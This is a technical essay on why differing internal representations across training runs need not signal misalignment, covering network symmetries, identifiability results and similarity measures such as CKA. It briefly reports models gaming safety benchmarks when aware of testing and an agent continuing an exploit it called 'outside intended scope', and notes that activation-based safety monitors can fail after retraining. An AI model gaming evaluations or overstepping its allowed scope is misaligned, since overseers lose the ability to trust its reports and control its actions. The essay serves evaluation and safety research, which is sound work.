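# Why differing internal representations across training runs need not signal misalignment

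## Training runs, internal representations and misalignment

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring the error in its outputs and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, many thousands of times. Two networks trained by the same procedure can perform almost equally well and still encode their inputs quite differently. This matters to people who inspect the internals of AI models for safety, because a change in internals could mean that a model has picked up goals its developers never intended, but it could also occur without any such goals.

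In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points. All four got between 58.65% and 58.84% of test images right. When the researchers paired individual neurons across two of the networks, some neurons had matches with correlations close to 1, while the best matches for others had correlations of only about 0.3.

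### What a training run leaves to chance

A training run is one complete training of a network from a given starting point, dataset order and set of settings. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) distinguishes the training recipe from the random seed, which is the number that fixes the run's random choices. The recipe is everything else needed for training (architecture, dataset, optimisation method, settings).

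Those choices are mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. The software draws the initial weights at random. The data is split into small batches, and a shuffle determines which examples share a batch and when they are used. Many recipes add more randomness, such as random cropping and flipping of images, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. In language models, the shuffle can also change what the training sequences contain. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied small language models at five sizes with ten random seeds each. Their software shuffled documents before packing them into training sequences, so each seed produced sequences that no other seed's run contained.

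Fixing the random seed does not remove all randomness from training. The low-level libraries that do the arithmetic often run in a slightly unpredictable way because it is faster, and a developer can turn this off but cannot control it with a seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied one source of randomness at a time over 100 runs of a small image classifier. They found that each source alone, including library arithmetic, produced about as much variation as all of them together. They then changed a single weight by a single bit, the smallest change possible. After three passes through the data, the accuracies of the altered network and the original differed by more than ten percentage points. Both ended up near 90%, but across repeated runs these one-bit changes produced roughly as much variation as a new set of initial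 weights.

Some systems are less sensitive to rounding differences. *The FID Lottery* (2026) traced the variation between runs of an image generator to the intended random draws. Varying only the random noise in the training objective reproduced 77% of the usual spread between seeds, varying only the initial weights reproduced 67%, and varying only the data order reproduced 51% (the three overlap, so they don't add up to 100%). The paper also reports 24 retraining runs with all of these fixed, so that only rounding differences between processors remained, and concludes that numerical noise was not the driver of the variation. How much rounding matters therefore seems to depend on the system and on what is measured, and it would be rash to assume either answer for a large language model.

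### Representations and their geometry

As an input passes through a network, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations, one per neuron. This vector is the layer's representation of the input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per neuron.

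Representational geometry is the pattern of distances and angles among the rows. In a layer with only two neurons, each representation is a point on a plane. Suppose one training run puts a photograph of a house cat at (3, 1), a lynx at (3, 2) and a truck at (−2, 0), so the two cats are close together and the truck is far from both. A second run puts the same photographs at (−1, 3), (−2, 3) and (0, −2). Every coordinate has changed, but rotating the first set of points a quarter-turn anticlockwise about the origin gives the second set, so the geometry is the same. A third run that placed the lynx beside the truck would have a different geometry, and no rotation would make its points match those of the first two runs.

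Even the third run might label all three photographs correctly, since later layers also sort them. And some differences cannot affect the output, because networks have symmetries, which means their internals can be rearranged in certain ways without changing the output.

### From changed internals to changed goals

The inference under examination is that if a model's internals have changed, its goals may have changed too, because any goals it has are stored somewhere in those internals.

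It is reasonable to look for misalignment in a model's internal representations. Any disposition to deceive users or to follow instructions must be encoded in the model's weights and show up in its activations, whereas behavioural tests cover only a sample of situations. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot in general certify an alignment property over an open-ended range of inputs. He also cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that awareness of testing can inflate safety scores.

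Direct evidence also links some internal changes to bad behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 aspects of alignment as developers' standard methods adapted language models to new tasks. It reports that changes in behaviour were mirrored in directions inside the models that correspond to alignment-related concepts. A direction is a vector in a layer's activation space along which some property varies. The paper recommends monitoring representations routinely during adaptation. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), the experimenters measured the average shift that fine-tuning had caused in each layer's representations of the training queries, then added that shift to the original model while it processed other queries. The model misbehaved significantly more often than when they added a random vector.

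The random-vector control shows that the effect depended on which way the experimenters pushed the model's internals, not just on disturbing them.

Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks that behave alike may also use quite dissimilar representations. So a change of goals that affects behaviour should produce some internal difference, though many internal differences have nothing to do with goals. Inferring misalignment from differing representations alone reverses this logic, and would flag every retrained model.

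### Four comparisons that look alike

A finding that internal representations differ can come from at least four kinds of comparison, and chance affects each one differently. Much of the confusion comes from treating the results as a single kind of finding.

| Comparison | What differs by chance | What someone changed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one recipe | Initial weights, data order, other random steps of training, unseeded arithmetic | Nothing |
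| A model retrained from scratch with a changed recipe | In general, all of the same | Data, settings, architecture or training objective |
| One model before and after fine-tuning | Order of the new data, dropout, starting values of any added weights | Further training on new data |
| One model examined twice with an interpretability tool | Only the tool's own random choices | Nothing in the model |

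When two training runs use the same recipe and differ only in their random seed, nobody has changed anything on purpose. Differences between their internal representations are therefore ordinary variation, though they may still be harmful.

When a model is retrained with a changed recipe, differences from the old model can come from the change or from ordinary run-to-run variation. Reusing the old seed may not separate the two. The one-bit experiment suggests that, at least in small image classifiers, if a changed recipe alters even one weight slightly, training can amplify the discrepancy into the full run-to-run variation. Jordan replicated that result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. An evaluator who sees a difference between the old and new models therefore needs several runs of the old recipe, and ideally of the new one too, before attributing the difference to the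 change.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. The models before and after fine-tuning can be compared much more closely than two models trained from different seeds. The new model starts from the old one's weights, so neuron 12 before is normally still a sensible counterpart of neuron 12 after, and one set of activations can be subtracted from the other, as in the fine-tuning experiment above. The same subtraction across two seeds would make little sense because the neurons have no common order. Findings about fine-tuning drift, and the worry that repeated modification gradually erodes alignment, therefore don't transfer automatically to models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning also involves chance. Jordan found that repeated fine-tuning runs of one language model, BERT-Large, produced networks of genuinely different quality.

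In the last comparison, the model hasn't changed. Some tools for reading a network's internals are themselves small trained networks, and randomness in their training can affect the readings. Klabunde and colleagues note that training is a source of instability in model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map. If two readings of one frozen model differ, the difference comes from the tool or the sample of inputs. A claim that the model has drifted should at least rest on a difference larger than that.

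### A definition of misalignment that one can test

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims, or act in ways, that its developers did not intend. Published definitions differ on borderline cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes conflicts with the intentions of users, particular communities or society as a whole. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind document *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use a narrower definition, under which the system must knowingly cause harm against the developer's intent. An AI agent that overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs maintenance has, in their terms, made a mistake. They use "knowingly" broadly, however, to include an instinctive bias instilled by training. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) defines misalignment by the system's objectives, so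 that a misaligned system is trying to do something its designers don't want. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned in this sense, because it failed at something its designers did want.

None of this can be tested until someone has written down what the developers intended. Großmann argues that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event, so if any harmful result can count as "unintended", misalignment explains every failure and no observation could refute it. Outcomes alone cannot show whether a system is aligned, because an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Großmann proposes judging conduct against a standard fixed in advance, as negligence law does. He doubts that human values as a whole could supply such a standard, but he allows that narrow targets can, such as a rule that restricts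 an agent to approved actions. A narrow target is enough for comparing two models.

Suppose a coding agent may edit only files inside its project folder, but a retrained version sometimes edits files elsewhere. If it misread a file path, that is an error. If it now also fails at ordinary jobs it used to finish, it has probably lost capability. If it stays inside the folder but writes longer comments, only its style has changed, even if its activations look very different. The case for misalignment is strong when the agent can state the rule and could finish the job without breaking it, but breaks it more often than before. Großmann gives a real example of this sort from the 2026 OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident. In a quote taken from an investigation by the evaluation group METR, an agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then carried on because its peers were doing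 it.

The word "tendency" means that one has to sample repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took at least 30 samples per question from a fixed model in most of their experiments and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, the same wrong outcome repeated, and variance is the scatter. They associate systematic misalignment with bias. That is helpful, but consistency alone doesn't reveal a goal, since a model that never learned some piece of chemistry may give the same wrong answer every time. Also, they measure variance by asking one model repeatedly, while the textbook version comes from retraining with different seeds. A model can be perfectly consistent with itself and still differ from one trained on another seed.

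### Three grades of functional equivalence

Claims that two networks "do the same thing" need the same care. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs on a stated set of inputs, but people use "functional equivalence" and similar phrases for three quite different findings.

An equal score is the weakest form of similarity between training runs. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of a test set could be wrong on the same images or on entirely different ones, so they might disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the set. Summers and Dinneen found that their networks disagreed on 10.7% of images on average, although their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points. Jordan ran one recipe 60,000 times and found a test image that 36.2% of the networks classified correctly. Yet the networks that scored well on one half of the test set did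 almost no better than average on the other half, so they were about equally good even though they made different mistakes.

Language models show a similar gap. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy stayed mostly steady across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a kappa of about 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If two models would agree by chance on a quarter of four-option questions, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to roughly 62% of them. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the figure may well be different for larger ones.

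Identical outputs on every item of a test set would be a much stronger finding, but only about that set. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) varied initial weights and data order and found no effect on accuracy for inputs like the training data. On out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those used in training and routine testing, accuracy often changed by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90. A difference between runs therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because it comes from the random seed.

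Two networks match in the strongest sense when they give the same output on every possible input. No finite test can establish this for an open-ended range of inputs, but algebra sometimes can, when one network is an exact rearrangement of the other.

An evaluator who finds that two models differ internally can first set aside the differences that cannot change any output, then choose a suitable measure for the rest and compare the result with the spread across repeated runs. The next step is to test whether one network can use the other's representations, whether the same features and circuits recur, and whether the two models behave alike on unfamiliar inputs. The evaluator can then look for changes linked to harmful behaviour and, finally, judge how much all the evidence should raise or lower the suspicion of misalignment.

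## Setting aside differences that cannot change the output

Reordering neurons is the simplest of the symmetries that leave a network's output unchanged. If two neurons swap places in a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), and the weights into and out of each neuron move with it, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order and gets the same total. This works for any activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. The number of possible orders for a layer of 1,024 neurons has more than 2,600 digits, and ordinary training recipes don't favour any one of these orders.

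Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the input to a ReLU neuron doubles, its output doubles. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to the input) and halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Any other positive factor works too. Reordering neurons preserves the distances and angles between representations, as Klabunde and colleagues note, but rescaling some neurons more than others generally changes both.

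Two layers with no activation function between them allow much more freedom. Call their weight matrices W₁ and W₂, so that the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Choose any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, and the two changes cancel:

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden representation has changed from W₁x to QW₁x. For example, let W₁ be the identity matrix, W₂ = (1, 1) and Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

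| | Original network | After inserting Q |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | [[1, 1], [0, 1]] |
| Second-layer weights | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for input (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden vector for input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Outputs for the two inputs | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Cosine between the hidden vectors | 0 | 0.71 |

A cosine of 0 means the hidden vectors are at right angles, and 0.71 means they are 45 degrees apart. Both networks output the sum of the two input numbers for every possible input, but someone who looked only at the hidden layer might conclude that the second network treats the two inputs as related and the first does not.

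A ReLU between the layers would break this equivalence. For the input (−1, 1), the original network would have the hidden vector (0, 1) and output 1. The altered network would also have the hidden vector (0, 1), but its second layer gives the second neuron zero weight, so it would output 0. The two networks would still have the same output for every input without negative numbers, so a test set of such inputs would never reveal the difference.

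Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain pairs of matrices that can change together without changing the model's output. Their attention heads control how much information each token (a word or piece of a word) takes from other tokens. A head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and uses only the dot products between them. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how one can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the keys, and do the same with a head's value and output matrices. It also describes how one can reorder the heads without changing the output.

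*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that position encodings such as RoPE, which rotates queries and keys according to a token's place in the text, can restrict these symmetries. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), rescaling a head's queries and keys by reciprocal factors still leaves the output unchanged with RoPE. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) applies the strictest standard of functional equivalence to such changes, requiring the same predictions on every possible input, up to machine precision.

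For ordinary ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling may be nearly the only differences that cannot change the output. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that two networks meeting certain technical conditions can compute the same function only if they match up to reordering and positive rescaling. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs an exception, a network in which each pair of neighbouring layers has no further freedom but the three layers together do. The early layers produce values only within a limited range, where every ReLU neuron in the third layer is switched on, so that layer acts as a linear one and restores the sort of freedom in the Q example.

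### Every solution of a linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) extended the Q example in *Not all solutions are created equal*. For networks with two linear layers, they derived a formula for all the sets of weights that solve a given task as well as possible. A single matrix could compute anything such a network computes, but the network has a hidden layer to study. If this layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers, every local minimum of the training error is global. The best solutions form a continuous surface in the space of weights, called the solution manifold. Moving along it changes the weights and the hidden representations but not the outputs on the training data.

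The formula divides the space of inputs into three parts. Suppose a network predicts the rent of a flat from its floor area, its door number and its number of saunas, and no flat in the training data has a sauna. Floor area is then a relevant direction. Door number is observed but irrelevant, because it varies in the training data without helping to predict the rent. The number of saunas is unobserved. (In general, a direction can be a mixture of several features.)

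The first layer must carry all the relevant directions into the hidden layer without merging them, but it can stretch and tilt them freely. It can also carry irrelevant directions, even into the same part of the hidden space as the relevant ones, as long as enough of the irrelevant information also appears elsewhere in that space for the second layer to subtract the interference. The weights on unobserved directions can take any value, since no training example uses them.

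A network's hidden representations can take almost any form without changing its output. Braun and colleagues gave a network 16 items, such as a pea, each encoded as a random vector, and trained it to output each item's place in a hierarchy (alive, a plant, a vegetable and so on). They found weights that solve the task while the hidden activations, plotted as a grid of neurons and items, form a picture of an elephant. The network's similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of every pair of hidden representations, has plenty of structure but doesn't reflect the hierarchy. This proves that such solutions exist, but the researchers searched for this one deliberately, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training finds one.

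The similarity matrix can vary less if the weights must meet requirements beyond minimum training error. Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution. The last column of the table follows from their formulas.

| Class of solution | Extra demand on the weights | Unique similarity matrix on the training data? | Fixed output for unobserved directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | No | No |
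| Least-squares | Smallest overall input-to-output matrix, W₂W₁ | No | Yes |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden activations and second-layer weights | Yes | No |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest weights in both layers | Yes | Yes |

"Smallest" here means the smallest sum of squared entries. Braun and colleagues call representations task-specific where the training data alone determine the similarity matrix, and task-agnostic where the matrix also depends on which solution one picks. Even task-specific representations can differ by a rotation or reflection, so the activity of individual neurons remains arbitrary. The two unique matrices generally differ. In the hierarchy task, the solutions with minimum representation norm show the hierarchy, while those with minimum weight norm mix it with input statistics.

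In the earlier example, where the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), only the sum of the two input numbers is relevant. The minimum-weight solution discards their difference, so both inputs get the same hidden vector and the cosine is 1. Three networks that compute the same function can thus have cosines of 0, 0.71 and 1.

Braun and colleagues then changed the networks' weights at random for 100 steps, keeping them on the solution manifold. At the start they fitted a linear decoder, a separate set of weights that reads the answer from the hidden layer. The network's outputs stayed the same because its second layer changed to compensate for changes in its first, but the fixed decoder's error rose rapidly. A safety monitor that reads a model's activations through a fixed linear classifier could fail in the same way after retraining, and that alone would not mean that the model's behaviour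 had changed.

On these walks, correlations between two networks' similarity matrices fluctuated unpredictably if either network was task-agnostic, even when both computed the same function. The correlations stayed steady when both networks were task-specific.

The function can also change while the representation stays the same. If W₂ changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1) while W₁ stays fixed, the hidden layer is identical for every input, but the output for (0, 1) goes from 1 to −1. An evaluator who finds the hidden layer unchanged still has to check how the later layers use it.

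### Why trained networks may look alike anyway

Networks trained on the same task often develop similar representations, which is puzzling given all this freedom. Braun and colleagues considered three practical advantages that might push networks towards task-specific representations: generalisation, robustness to noisy inputs and robustness to noisy weights.

Optimising for generalisation has no such effect. The error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and inserting a Q does not change that product, so a network can generalise as well as possible with almost any hidden layer. The same is true of optimising for robustness to input noise. Noise of variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² to the expected error, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Only least-squares solutions minimise this, and their representations can be task-agnostic.

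Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs, so W₁X contains their hidden representations. The hidden activations multiply any error in the second-layer weights, and the second-layer weights multiply any error in the first. Irrelevant information makes the activations larger without improving the output, so it makes the network more fragile. Only solutions of minimum representation norm minimise this sum, and they all share one similarity matrix.

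Braun and colleagues suggest that representations may converge because training favours robustness of this kind, for instance through penalties on large weights. This is plausible, but they deliberately leave the training algorithm out of their analysis, so it can't show how close a real network comes to any of these classes.

No complete formula of this kind exists for nonlinear networks in general, so Braun and colleagues experimented with ReLU networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took a trained network with 1,024 hidden neurons and adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every image in the training set. This equivalence is weaker than in the linear case because the probabilities behind each prediction could change, and so could the predictions for new images.

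They also made changes that preserve the output exactly. They rescaled neurons, added neurons with zero outgoing weights, and duplicated neurons while halving each copy's outgoing weights. These exact changes alone were enough to produce a task-agnostic similarity matrix. They also altered the first-layer weights only in directions that the training images never use, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image.

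The researchers applied these changes to networks trained from eight random starting points. Without noise, none of the changes raised the error on test images. Noise in the images harmed only the networks with altered weights in unobserved directions. Noise in the weights left those networks no worse off than the originals, but it did more harm to the rescaled networks and those with extra neurons. Networks with duplicated neurons were harmed less than those with useless ones because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. Two networks with the same test error may therefore respond quite differently to noise in their inputs or weights.

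### When equal outputs force similar representations

The last representation before the output is less free than those in the middle of a network. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that give an output y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z))

Here f(x) is the last-layer representation of the input x, g(y) is a vector for the output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs z. In a language model, x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

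Roeder and colleagues proved that if two such models assign the same probabilities for every input, their last-layer representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, provided that the outputs are diverse enough. The proof is short. Take two outputs, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(a) − g(b))·f(x). Since both models give the same probabilities, this number must be the same in both:

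(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

where the primes mark the second model. Each pair of outputs supplies one linear equation. If the representation has M dimensions, then M independent pairs determine it completely, and solving the equations gives f(x) = Af′(x), with the same matrix A for every input.

The diversity condition provides M independent pairs and requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a representation of about 1,000 dimensions easily meets this requirement, but an image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional last layer does not.

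The matrix A is as unrestricted as Q was, so it can change distances and angles. Two models with identical outputs on every input may therefore have different representational geometry, and a similarity score such as CKA (centred kernel alignment) can fall below its maximum. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) cites a stronger result for contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs of examples from mismatched ones. Under certain conditions on the data, their representations are equal up to a rigid transformation, which preserves all distances.

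To test whether the theorem is relevant in practice, Roeder and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The versions' last layers were much closer to linear maps of one another than the three earlier layers tested. This fits the theory, but the versions differed in size rather than seed and did not give identical outputs, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. In experiments on images, two runs were more linearly similar when the networks were larger or trained on more data.

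### When outputs are only close

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether models with nearly equal probabilities also have representations that are nearly equal up to a linear map. They first measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and gives little weight to very unlikely outputs. They proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no linear map makes nearly equal.

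Their construction starts with a model that groups its inputs into clusters, one for each label. A second model arranges the clusters differently, so that cats might lie next to trucks instead of dogs. Both models give every input the same top label and differ only in how they rank the other labels. Lengthening the vectors g(y) in both models raises the probability of the top label, so the differences among the other labels hardly affect the KL divergence between the models' outputs. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 cut this divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of representations are linear maps of each other, never rose above 0.001.

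For data with one correct label per input, two models can therefore both have almost perfect training loss and yet have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real training runs. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers had test losses of 1.18 and 1.19, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. In one, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The experiment shows that clusters can change places in practice, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical.

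Nielsen and colleagues also constructed a distance that does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares log-probabilities across the labels, so disagreements about unlikely labels also count. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. This guarantee is weak for large models because the dissimilarity can never exceed 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005. Even the two-dimensional image classifiers were too far apart for the bound to be useful. In synthetic experiments with 20 seeds for each network width, wider networks tended to be closer both in this distance and in their representations.

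In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, obtained a simpler guarantee from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. If two models have similar enough logits, their last-layer representations must be nearly linear maps of each other. KL divergence gives the same assurance only when no probability gets too close to zero:

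(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence

where τ is a floor below which neither model's probabilities fall. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be minute for the bound to be of any use.

The follow-up also tested the effect on distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teachers sorted images of birds into 33 classes with 91% accuracy, and a linear classifier could read an attribute such as crest colour from their last layer 92% of the time. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified 93% of the images correctly, but the attribute could be read from their last layer only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. For students trained to match the logits, the figures were 92% for classification and 72% to 75% for the attribute.

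A concept can therefore disappear from the linear structure of a model's last layer while the model's accuracy stays the same. If an evaluator's probe for some safety-relevant concept stopped working on a distilled model, that alone would not show that the model behaved differently. The bird models had only ten dimensions in the last layer, though, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. None of these theorems covers earlier layers, where much interpretability work is done. The 2025 paper calls the identifiability of intermediate representations an open problem.

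### Inputs that the training data never covered

Whether a difference is harmless depends on the inputs one has in mind. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, every best solution has the form

W₂W₁ = B + ZPᵤ

B is the smallest matrix that solves the task, Pᵤ picks out the unobserved part of an input, and Z is arbitrary. The second term is zero for every training example but can be anything for an input with an unobserved part. In the rent problem, one solution might add nothing for a sauna, another might add £1,000 for each sauna, and a third might subtract £1,000. All three predict the same rent for every flat without a sauna, so testing on such flats cannot distinguish them.

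Comparing the hidden layers on the training data may not help either. Solutions of minimum representation norm all have the same similarity matrix on the training inputs, but the training data don't constrain their outputs in unobserved directions. Two networks can therefore match in both output and geometry on every training example and still give different outputs for an input with an unobserved feature, such as a flat with a sauna.

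Language models are not linear, so the comparison is loose. The danger is similar, though, because networks that differ only in random seed can produce very different outputs on out-of-distribution inputs.

Exact symmetries, such as reordering neurons, rescaling a ReLU neuron, or inserting a matrix Q and its inverse between two linear layers, preserve the output for every input because the changes cancel algebraically. To claim such a symmetry, an evaluator should write down the transformation, apply it to one model's weights, and check that the result matches the other model's weights. Finding a transformation that lines up the activations on a test set is much weaker evidence, since it does not show that they line up on other inputs.

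An exact symmetry guarantees that two versions of a model give the same outputs now, but later training can affect them differently. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that rescaling an attention head's queries and keys changes the gradients, which determine how far training moves each weight. In a two-layer network with one weight per layer, the output is w₂w₁x, so the weights 1 and 1 give the same function as 10 and 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product w₂w₁ about 50 times as much with the second pair of weights as with the first. Models that are interchangeable before fine-tuning therefore need to be compared again afterward.

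Separately trained networks will rarely be exact rearrangements of each other. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, some neurons had no close counterpart in the other network, so reordering and rescaling could not account for the whole difference. The evaluator has to measure the difference that remains after correcting for both.

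## Choosing a measure of representational similarity

A similarity measure reduces two tables of activations to a single number. Let X and Y be the tables for two layers, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The standard first step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean. Every measure ignores some differences between the tables, so choosing a measure means deciding which ones to ignore.

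### Three measures and what they ignore

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two layers by finding a weighted sum of each layer's neurons such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds the next-best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, which is 1 when the two layers are linear maps of each other. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) describes this property as especially suitable for neural networks, because a layer's output typically passes through a linear map and a shift before the network uses it again.

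The orthogonal Procrustes distance is stricter. It rotates or reflects one table to bring it as close as possible to the other, then adds up the squared differences that remain. The result is

d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes. Because the distance depends on the overall size of the activations, researchers often scale both tables to a norm of 1 first. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2.

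Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of the activations of one neuron from each layer across all the inputs. CKA can also be computed by comparing the layers' similarity matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, entry by entry, so it is high when pairs of inputs that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other. It is 1 if X and Y differ only by a rotation or reflection and one overall scale factor.

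| Change to one layer | CCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Rotating or reflecting the whole layer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Multiplying the whole layer by one factor | Ignored | Ignored only after scaling to norm 1 | Ignored |
| Multiplying neurons by different factors | Ignored | Registered | Registered |
| Applying any other invertible matrix | Ignored | Registered | Registered |

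Kornblith and colleagues gave two reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore every invertible linear transformation. First, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all such transformations gives every full-rank layer the same score. An evaluator comparing layers with 4,096 neurons on 2,000 sentences could then learn nothing from the score. Second, networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and CCA ignores which components are large.

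Each of the three measures either misses some changes that can affect the output or responds to some that cannot. For instance, rescaling ReLU neurons can lower CKA even when the next layer's weights compensate and the output stays the same. Giving every neuron the same variance before computing CKA removes that effect, but the score then depends on how the layer is rotated.

### Matching layers across seeds

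Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers that had the same ten-layer design but different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another, which should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% and 10.6% for two versions of CCA and 11.1% for projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a refinement that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

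Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test on two newer designs, using ten networks of each. CKA found the corresponding layer 96% of the time in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but only 35% of the time in a small vision transformer. Procrustes scored 19% on ResNet-18 and 18% on the transformer. PWCCA scored 12.5% and 8.3%, the same as guessing among ResNet-18's eight blocks and the transformer's twelve.

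CKA is good at finding what networks trained from different seeds have in common, at least in convolutional networks. But a measure could do this well and still fail to detect a change that ruins a network's performance.

### Two examples where CKA misleads

Take the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and call the two coordinates x₁ and x₂. The task is to output x₁. Three networks have these hidden layers:

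- A = (x₁, 0)
- B = (x₁, 10x₂)
- C = (0, 10x₂)

With second-layer weights of (1, 0), networks A and B produce the same output for every input. B also carries an irrelevant input direction, as many of the linear networks in the previous section could. C has lost x₁, and no later layer can recover it.

The columns already have a mean of zero. AᵀA has a single nonzero entry, 4, while BᵀB has 4 and 400 on its diagonal and CᵀC has only the 400. The scores are

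CKA(A, B) = 4² / (4 × √(4² + 400²)) ≈ 0.01

CKA(B, C) = 400² / (√(4² + 400²) × 400) ≈ 0.99995

The two networks look almost entirely unrelated even though their outputs are identical, and the network that can no longer do the task looks almost identical to one that can. The other measures do not solve this problem.

| Measure | A and B (same function) | B and C (task lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, where 1 is a perfect match | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
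| Squared Procrustes distance after scaling, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 the maximum | 1.80 | 0.01 |
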